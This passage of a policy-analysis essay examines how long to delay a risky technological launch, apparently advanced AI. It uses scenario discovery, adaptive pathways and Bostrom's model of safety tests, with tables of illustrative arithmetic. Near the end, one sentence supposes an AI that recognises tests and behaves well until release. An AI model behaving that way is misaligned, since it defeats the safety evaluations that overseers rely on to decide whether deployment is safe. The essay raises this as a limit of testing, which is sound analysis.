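*Longest delay that is no worse than going at once, for a transition risk of 10% today and very large V. Illustrative arithmetic.*

These are upper limits, not recommendations, because the best delay is always shorter. In the right-hand column, where safety progress is slow, doubling the hazard from 0.1% to 0.2% a year cuts the longest acceptable wait from 88 years to ten, and a slightly higher hazard makes any wait unacceptable. A government that looked only at the first row could think it was acceptable to wait most of a century.

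Lamontagne's team also found that by the end of the century, earlier action matters more for the climate than climate sensitivity does, as he explains in Discover's *Few Remaining Paths Lead to a Tolerable Amount of Climate Change*. Emission cuts would make little difference for the first 20 to 30 years. The length of a delay also matters. In the sample from the PRIM search, with hazards up to 1% and risk-reduction rates up to 20%, a three-year delay is worse than going at once in 25% of futures, a ten-year delay in 39% and a thirty-year delay in 71%. Those shares depend on the ranges, but their order doesn't, because in any future where a short delay is worse than going at once, the longer delays are too.

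Lamontagne concludes more broadly that uncertainty can be a good reason to act immediately rather than an excuse for delay. This is sound for emissions, because carbon dioxide accumulates and waiting can't be undone, while cutting too fast mostly wastes money. It doesn't apply to a dangerous transition, where a mistake in either direction may be permanent. Supporters of a moratorium could use the same lesson to argue for an immediate pause, and opponents for an immediate launch. The table gives both sides more specific points to debate.

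### Repairing a policy

Some analysts have applied scenario discovery to policies produced by optimisation. In a thesis at the Politecnico di Milano, Ferrari (2021) took emissions paths that were optimal in a model with fine regional detail and retested them under other assumptions about economic development, climate damage and emissions from land use. Ferrari recorded the effects on welfare, temperature and inequality, then used a scenario discovery algorithm to look for the inputs that drove the results. Used this way, the method mainly shows when an optimal policy stops being a good one. The same could be done with Bostrom's table of best dates, by testing each date in the futures he didn't design it for.

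Recording several results separately also helps in analyzing the dispute over whose survival counts. Uncertain Futures notes that analysts have applied scenario discovery to one measure of performance at a time, to avoid adding together measures of different things. If analysts ran one search for each standard of whose survival counts, comparing the two sets of boxes would show how much of the disagreement about the date comes from values.

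In his chapter on carbon taxes and technology subsidies, Lempert uses the failures found in stress tests to choose the mix of the two. A government can also add a second instrument to cover the futures in which the first does badly, which it can't do when it is choosing only a date.

A government could also combine a delay with a second policy. Suppose the hazard is 0.8% a year and the transition risk is 10%, falling at 10% a year. A ten-year delay then has an 88.9% chance of success, about one percentage point lower than going at once. If the government also paid for enough research to make the risk fall at 15% a year, the chance would rise to 90.3%, and the delay would be better than going at once. Cutting the hazard to 0.6% a year instead, perhaps through better defences against pandemics, would raise the chance to 90.7%. An analyst who varied only the length of the delay would miss both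 options, because they change the rates that determine the best date.

It is unclear whether such spending would work, because nobody has measured how much faster the transition risk falls for each extra dollar of safety research. Economists, by contrast, have decades of data on how people respond to taxes. A government could use the repair to see what the programme would have to achieve, then ask researchers whether that is realistic.

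### Decisions with no second attempt

The climate studies have better data than the delay model, but the difference is smaller than one might expect. McInerney and colleagues took their distribution of climate sensitivity from published observational research and used their own subjective estimates for the other three inputs. Even the published distribution was wide, with 90% of it between 1.0°C and 9.4°C. The top of that range is about nine times the bottom, and the estimates of background hazard derived from Ord's and the superforecasters' forecasts differ by about the same ratio.

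The larger difference is in what people can learn later. Scientists can keep measuring temperatures and ocean currents, and use each decade of data to test climate models. A near miss in an earlier system may be informative about transition risk, but nobody can observe many transitions and count the failures.

Climate policy also allows corrections. Marangoni and colleagues (2021) measured how much more robust abatement becomes if governments adapt it over time instead of following a fixed path. A government that has cut emissions too slowly can cut them faster in the next decade, although it can't undo all the warming. In a one-time transition, the government can use what it learns to extend the wait or end it early, but it can't change the date after the launch. Findings that adaptive policies are more robust therefore apply to the waiting period, not to the transition itself.

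In the worst event in the modified DICE model, the circulation shuts down permanently and the economy suffers, but governments still choose how much to emit. If the transition ends in extinction, there are no later choices and no partial losses. This makes it hard to apply the climate study's most useful tool, the average of the worst 1% of cases, to the transition.

In DICE, each future leads to one definite result, so the worst 1% of futures is also the worst 1% of results. In the delay model, each future leads only to a probability of success. Every delay in the four-future example carries at least a 2% chance of catastrophe, even in the most favourable future. The worst 1% of outcomes is therefore catastrophe for every delay, so a government could not use it to rank them. The analyst instead has to calculate the chance of success in each future and average the lowest 1% of those chances.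 That works, but it measures how low the chance of success could be rather than how bad the outcome could be.

The same problem affects the idea of giving up a little on average to gain a lot in the worst cases. A small loss of average economic output is a tolerable price for insurance. In the delay model with very large V, the average loss is a higher probability of catastrophe rather than a loss of money. A government could still accept it because it distrusts its own estimates.

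### How people use the scenarios

All these studies assume that a decision-maker can understand the result. Parker and colleagues tested this for scenario discovery with two experiments and interviews. In the experiments, people compared descriptions of the same kind of failure that used the original inputs with ones that used rotated inputs, which combine several inputs into a single condition. They preferred the rotated versions because they were simpler and more accurate, but mainly when the combined inputs were similar in kind.

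This is encouraging for the sloping rule in the delay example, which combines two yearly rates, but less so for any rule that combines the hazard with V, because a yearly probability and a number of years of life have little in common.

In the interviews, experts compared scenarios found by computer search with scenarios written by traditional methods. They found the written ones easier to understand and more useful for scoping, the early stage of working out what a decision involves. They thought the computed ones contained more relevant information and were more useful for seeing trade-offs and choosing between options. For a decision about delay, this suggests using written scenarios, such as a pause that pushes development underground, to decide what the model should include, and computed ones later to choose a policy.

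Preferences and expert opinions are weaker evidence than decisions. People may like a simple, accurate rule and then ignore it, or use it confidently in a case it doesn't cover. A more demanding test would give one group of officials a failure map and another a single best date, then ask both to choose a delay. The experimenter could then announce a higher hazard and see which group changes its delay, and whether the change is in the right direction.

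## Turning the map into a conditional delay

A government that adopts a ten-year delay can watch for the conditions in which the delay fails and change course if they appear. To do this, it needs signposts (observable quantities), a trigger for each one (the value at which it will act), and a response prepared in advance. All figures for the delay example are again illustrative arithmetic.

### From a limit to a trigger

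In one box from the PRIM search, a ten-year delay is usually worse than transitioning immediately if the hazard is above 0.3% a year and safety work lowers the transition risk by less than 10% a year. The signposts are estimates of those two rates. The alarm goes off when the first estimate is above its limit and the second is below its limit, and the response might be to end the delay early.

The density and coverage of the box then show how reliable the alarm is. With a density of 79%, 21% of the sampled futures that set off the alarm would be false alarms, even if the measurements were perfect. The alarm would also miss 29% of the failing futures, because coverage is 71%. A government that intends to cancel the delay as soon as the alarm sounds should choose a smaller, denser box to reduce false alarms.

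The trigger also has to leave time to act. If the estimated hazard is rising by 0.02 percentage points a year and it takes two years to end the delay, the government should act at 0.26%.

The limits change during the wait. When the transition risk is 10% and falls at 10% a year, a ten-year delay is better than launching immediately at any hazard up to 0.68%. After five years the risk has dropped to 6.1%, so further waiting can reduce it by less, and the remaining five years are worthwhile only if the hazard is below about 0.50%. At a hazard of 0.6%, a government would be right to choose the ten-year delay over an immediate launch at the start, and then to end the delay after five years. The analyst therefore has to redraw the map during the wait.

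### Two methods of adaptive planning

Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, combine two methods from long-term planning, mainly for water management. The first is dynamic adaptive planning, which they call by its earlier name, Adaptive Policymaking. Planners set objectives, write a basic plan and strengthen it with four kinds of immediate action. They then choose signposts and triggers, and prepare four kinds of response.

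| Action | Purpose | Possible example for a ten-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| Mitigating (immediate) | Reduce likely harm from the plan | Fund medicine for people who might die during the wait |
| Hedging (immediate) | Reduce or spread possible harm | Stockpile vaccines against a pandemic |
| Seizing (immediate) | Take likely opportunities | Study the safety of existing systems |
| Shaping (immediate) | Make success more likely | Negotiate inspections with rival states |
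| Defensive (triggered) | Protect the plan without changing it | Tighten inspections after a state cheats |
| Corrective (triggered) | Adjust the plan | Shorten the delay when the hazard rises |
| Capitalizing (triggered) | Use an opportunity to improve results | Launch sooner after a safety breakthrough |
| Reassessment (triggered) | Reconsider the whole plan | Start again if a cure for ageing transforms death rates |

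The second method, adaptation pathways, deals with the order of decisions. Its central idea is the tipping point, the condition under which an action no longer meets its objectives. The date when that happens is the action's sell-by date, and it differs between futures. Planners draw the possible sequences of actions in a diagram like a metro map, with stations where they can change from one action to another. A scorecard lists the costs and benefits of each route.

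In an example map by Haasnoot and colleagues, the current policy begins to miss its targets after four years. One replacement lasts about five more years before planners have to choose again. Another lasts the full century in all but one scenario, and two others do so in every scenario. The dates can be approximate, such as 50 years on average, 40 at the earliest and 60 at the latest.

Planners often know which single quantity will make an action fail, such as a certain rise in sea level. When failure depends on several quantities together, scenario discovery can supply the tipping points, which are the limits of a box. In the delay model, the action is waiting, and its sell-by date is the best delay for each of the four futures used earlier. If the hazard is low, the best delay is 30 years with fast safety progress (A) and about 70 with slow progress (C). If the hazard is high, it is three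 years with fast progress (D) and zero with slow progress (B). Planners would therefore know from measuring the hazard whether to plan a short wait or a long one.

Haasnoot and colleagues cite David Collingridge's 1980 advice to keep decisions correctable when nobody knows what side effects a new technology will have. Decisions about a dangerous launch are correctable only while the launch is delayed.

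There is little evidence that these methods improve decisions. Haasnoot and colleagues applied their combined method to water management in the Rhine Delta and concluded only that it was worth further testing and use. They also quoted an older warning that nothing done in the short term can prove that a planning method works, and that watching one plan over time can't prove it either unless there is another plan to compare it with.

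### Three years, then a choice

The four futures suggest a simple conditional rule. The government waits three years and then launches if the hazard is high (0.8% a year). If the hazard is low (0.05%), it waits until year thirty.

| Future | Hazard | Fixed 10 years | Conditional rule, hazard read correctly | Conditional rule, hazard misread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Low | 95.8% | 98.0% | 92.5% |
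| B | High | 84.8% | 88.4% | 74.3% |
| C | Low | 91.4% | 93.1% | 90.4% |
| D | High | 88.9% | 90.4% | 78.3% |

*Chance of getting through both the wait and the transition.*

If the government reads the hazard correctly, the rule is better than the ten-year delay in every future, so ten years would be the worse choice under any set of weights. The rule's largest regret against the four fixed delays is 1.6 points, compared with 5.2 for ten years. With equal weights, the rule's average chance of success is 92.5%, compared with 90.4% for three years, the best of the fixed delays. Measured against every possible length of delay, the rule's largest regret is still 1.6 points, whereas any fixed delay has a largest regret of at least about 3.5.

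The 1.6 points are lost in future B, where the government should have launched at once but takes three years to find that out. The loss is small for what the government learns. A government that knew both rates today and picked the best of the four delays would average 92.9%, only 0.4 points more.

The two branches are identical until year three, so the delay can begin while legislators still disagree about the hazard. They could pass the law today and fund research to inform the later choice between them.

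### Reading the hazard

Three years without a catastrophe would reveal almost nothing about the hazard. The chance of avoiding one for that long is 97.6% at the high hazard and 99.9% at the low one, so someone who began by giving the high hazard a 50% probability would lower it only to 49.4%. Past centuries are not much help either, because the sources of danger have changed and an extinction would have left nobody to record it.

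The government therefore has to use proxies, such as the number of nuclear near misses, the state of arms control, or how easily a small group could make a dangerous pathogen. Experts would still have to judge how a change in these proxies affects the yearly chance of catastrophe. *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals to adapt* presents a framework for choosing and analysing signposts to get timely and reliable signals for water infrastructure. The reliability of signals about extinction risk is harder to check than that of water signals, which engineers can compare with later floods and droughts.

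Misreading the hazard can lead to large losses. If the hazard is high but the government thinks it is low, the government waits thirty years and loses 14.1 points in future B and 12.1 in D. If it makes the opposite mistake, it launches early and loses 5.6 points in A and 2.7 in C. Counting misreadings as possible futures raises the rule's largest regret to 15.7 points, the same as for a fixed thirty-year wait.

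If the four futures are equally likely, the conditional rule does worse on average than a simple three-year wait when the signal is wrong more than 24% of the time. Once the signal is wrong more than 16% of the time, the government should be more cautious and respond to an all-clear in year three by launching in year ten instead of year thirty.

Reading the hazard again would help much more than lengthening the first study. If the government misses the high hazard in year three but discovers it in year six and launches then, the loss shrinks from 14.1 points to 1.6 in future B, and from 12.1 to 0.3 in future D. But a second reading can't undo an early launch, so a false alarm still means an average loss of 4.1 points. A government that will read the hazard only once should worry most about missing a high hazard, while one that can keep checking should demand strong evidence of a high hazard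 before it launches in year three.

Late signals are less damaging than false ones. If the government learns the hazard only in year ten, the rule's average drops from 92.5% to 91.2%, still better than any of the four fixed delays. If there is no clear signal by year three but a reliable one will be available in year six, waiting for it averages 92.0%, compared with 90.4% for launching in year three. But if the relevant evidence is secret, the signal may not arrive until the government has to act.

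### Being able to stop and resume

A conditional rule works only if the government can hold the delay for as long as the rule requires and end it when the trigger occurs. Failing to end it would do more harm than an early collapse. In the two low-hazard futures, the average chance of success is 95.6% for a launch in year thirty and 91.4% for a launch in year three. With V very large, a 4.3% chance that the thirty-year wait never ends would cancel the advantage of waiting. If the wait collapsed in year ten, the average would be 93.6%, provided the launch was no more dangerous than a planned one.

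Bostrom describes a second way for a delay to become permanent, besides the habit of saying "not today". The people who influence the launch may always be neither very old nor very sick, so waiting is in their interest. By the time they have reason to want the launch, younger people with the same interest in waiting may have replaced them. He thinks competition would probably prevent endless postponement, and he worries more about a single dominant actor or an international body with wide discretion over timing. A law could reduce that discretion by ending the delay automatically unless the legislature renews it, although this would make it harder to stop an automatic launch after a false alarm.

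Bostrom also considers regulation that permits deployment once a system meets safety standards. This is a conditional delay with a trigger based on the transition risk. He thinks it might in theory be better than an outright ban, but that sensible criteria could be difficult to specify precisely enough.

### Bostrom's model of safety tests

The transition risk is easier to test than the background hazard, at least once the dangerous system exists. Bostrom models this with a decision-maker who has a finished AI system but doesn't know how dangerous it is. The initial risk of catastrophe is 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, and the decision-maker considers all seven equally likely.

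Safety work then lowers the risk, quickly at first and more slowly later. Researchers run a new test each time the risk has fallen 20% from its level at the previous test. If the current risk is *r*, the system fails the test with probability *r*. The decision-maker then updates the probabilities of the seven levels by Bayes' rule and decides whether to launch or keep waiting.

By the first test, the average risk over the seven levels has dropped from 50% to 40%. A pass lowers the decision-maker's estimate to 24%, and a fail raises it to 64%. A single test is poor at distinguishing systems with similar risks, since a system with a 10% risk passes 90% of the time and one with a 20% risk passes 80% of the time. Bostrom describes the tests as better at separating clearly terrible systems from the rest.

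He calculates the best policy by working backwards from a distant final date in steps of about 18 days. At each step, the policy specifies whether to launch or wait, given the time elapsed and the current probabilities. This kind of problem is called a partially observed Markov decision process (POMDP). He values each outcome with his earlier life-years model, which includes discounting, a better life after a successful launch, and each additional year of life counting for less than the one before.

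In one of his scenarios, the system exists from the start and the risk follows the schedule described earlier, which begins at 70% a year and later slows to 5% for five years and then to 2%. Without tests, the best fixed pause is 3.9 years. With tests, the length depends on how dangerous the system really is:

| True initial risk | Best pause if the risk is known | Average pause with tests |
|---|---|---|
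| 1% | None | 1.4 years |
| 5% | 3.6 months | 1.7 years |
| 20% | 1.3 years | 2.7 years |
| 50% | 1.3 years | 4.9 years |
| 80% | 6.3 years | 7.3 years |
| 95% | 6.3 years | 8.6 years |
| 99% | 6.3 years | 8.9 years |

The safest systems launch 2.5 years earlier than under the fixed pause, and the most dangerous wait five years longer. A 1% system still waits 1.4 years on average because the decision-maker starts with an average estimate of 50% and needs to see some passes before trusting it.

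Bostrom compares testing with the best fixed pause in eight scenarios. In the table, the rate of progress applies both to the development period and to the five slower years of the pause.

| Development period | Progress per year | Pause without tests | Pause with tests | Risk at launch without tests | Risk at launch with tests | Gain in expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 3.90 years | 5.05 years | 22.9% | 20.6% | 3.58% |
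| None | 10% | 6.30 years | 4.23 years | 15.4% | 16.9% | 2.95% |
| 5 years | 5% | 1.30 years | 3.23 years | 20.2% | 17.3% | 1.31% |
| 5 years | 10% | 1.50 years | 3.03 years | 15.1% | 11.5% | 1.71% |
| 10 years | 5% | 1.30 years | 2.05 years | 15.7% | 14.8% | 0.37% |
| 10 years | 10% | 1.30 years | 1.09 years | 9.1% | 9.1% | 0.45% |
| 20 years | 5% | 1.30 years | 0.93 years | 9.4% | 9.6% | 0.28% |
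| 20 years | 10% | 0.30 years | 0.25 years | 4.2% | 4.2% | 0.06% |

*Average pauses and risks across the seven levels. In the scenarios with a development period, the published risks fit the stated schedule only if the seven levels apply at the start of that period, although Bostrom's text places them at its end.*

Testing lengthens the average pause in four scenarios and shortens it in the other four. It lowers the risk at launch by as much as 3.6 points, but raises it in two scenarios. In the second row, testing shortens the pause by two years and raises the risk by 1.5 points, but the decision-maker still gains overall because fewer people die while waiting. A regulator who cared only about the risk at launch would call this a failure, and so might someone concerned with humanity's survival, for whom two years of background hazard matter much less.

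Expected utility rises in every row, but only slightly. It could not have fallen, because the tests are free and a decision-maker could ignore them. Bostrom attributes the small gain to the infrequent, insensitive tests he assumed, and notes that real tests might also guide safety research. In the first row's scenario, the tests come after about two months, seven months, twenty months and six years. They become rare when progress slows, although a government could presumably keep testing a system that had stopped improving.

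The model also assumes that a dangerous system is more likely to fail a test than a safe one. An AI that recognised tests and behaved well until its release would violate this assumption, and repeated passes would make the decision-maker more confident without good reason. Bostrom also stresses that tests are useful only if decision-makers are willing and able to act on the results.

### A prior or a range

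Bostrom's optimal policy depends on the uniform prior. Suppose an optimistic official thinks only the three lowest levels are possible, and that they are equally likely. After a failed first test, this official would estimate the risk at 13%, while Bostrom's decision-maker would estimate it at 64%. The two could reasonably disagree about whether to launch.

An analyst can use a failure map to describe how a testing rule behaves without choosing a prior. The analyst fixes a rule, such as "launch if the system passes the first three tests", and runs it for every initial risk in the range.

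| True initial risk | Chance of passing the first three tests | Risk at launch after the third test |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 66% | 10% |
| 50% | 30% | 26% |
| 80% | 10% | 41% |
| 99% | 4% | 51% |

*Illustrative arithmetic for Bostrom's tests.*

Both officials can accept this table. The optimist may like the rule because it rarely holds back a safe system. Someone who fears an initial risk of 50% would object to a 30% chance of launching a system that still carries a 26% risk of catastrophe. They could then compare the rule with a stricter one, such as five passes.

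Choosing between the two rules still requires a judgement about which initial risks are likely. Bostrom's method requires that judgement at the start and produces a complete policy, including what to do after any sequence of results. The map allows analysts to postpone the judgement, but someone has to propose the rules to test. An analyst could combine the methods by calculating Bostrom's optimal policy for several priors, then testing each policy over the full range of initial risks.

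### Testing the new rule

The conditional rule is also a policy, so the analyst has to run it through the procedure from the beginning. The four futures contain only two hazards, but a wider sample would include many between them, and for those the government needs an exact trigger. After three years, waiting until year thirty is better than launching then, as long as the hazard is below 0.16% with slow safety progress (2% a year) or 0.27% with fast progress (10% a year). A trigger of 0.2% is a reasonable compromise.

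In the sample from the PRIM search, the rule with this trigger is worse than going at once in about 25% of futures, about the same share as a fixed three-year delay. Most of these failures occur where the hazard is high and progress is slow, so even three years is too long. The rule also has a small failure region of its own, where the hazard is just under the trigger and progress is slow. At a hazard of 0.18% and progress of 2% a year, the government waits thirty years and has an 89.5% chance of success, compared with 90.0% for going at once. A second signpost that tracks the rate of progress would fix this.

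The rule fails more seriously when the analyst raises today's transition risk from 10% to 40%, with a high hazard and fast progress. It then launches in year three with a 68.7% chance of success, while a fixed ten-year delay would have given 78.7%. The government responded correctly to the high hazard but launched the technology while it was still far too dangerous.

The analyst could repair this by adding safety tests. If the hazard is high, the government launches in year three only if the tests suggest a low transition risk, and otherwise waits until year ten. The repaired rule needs its own failure map, because the tests can be wrong too. When the hazard is high, mistaking a 40% transition risk for a 10% one loses up to 10 points, while the opposite mistake loses at most 3.7. The government should therefore require strong evidence of safety from the tests before launching early.
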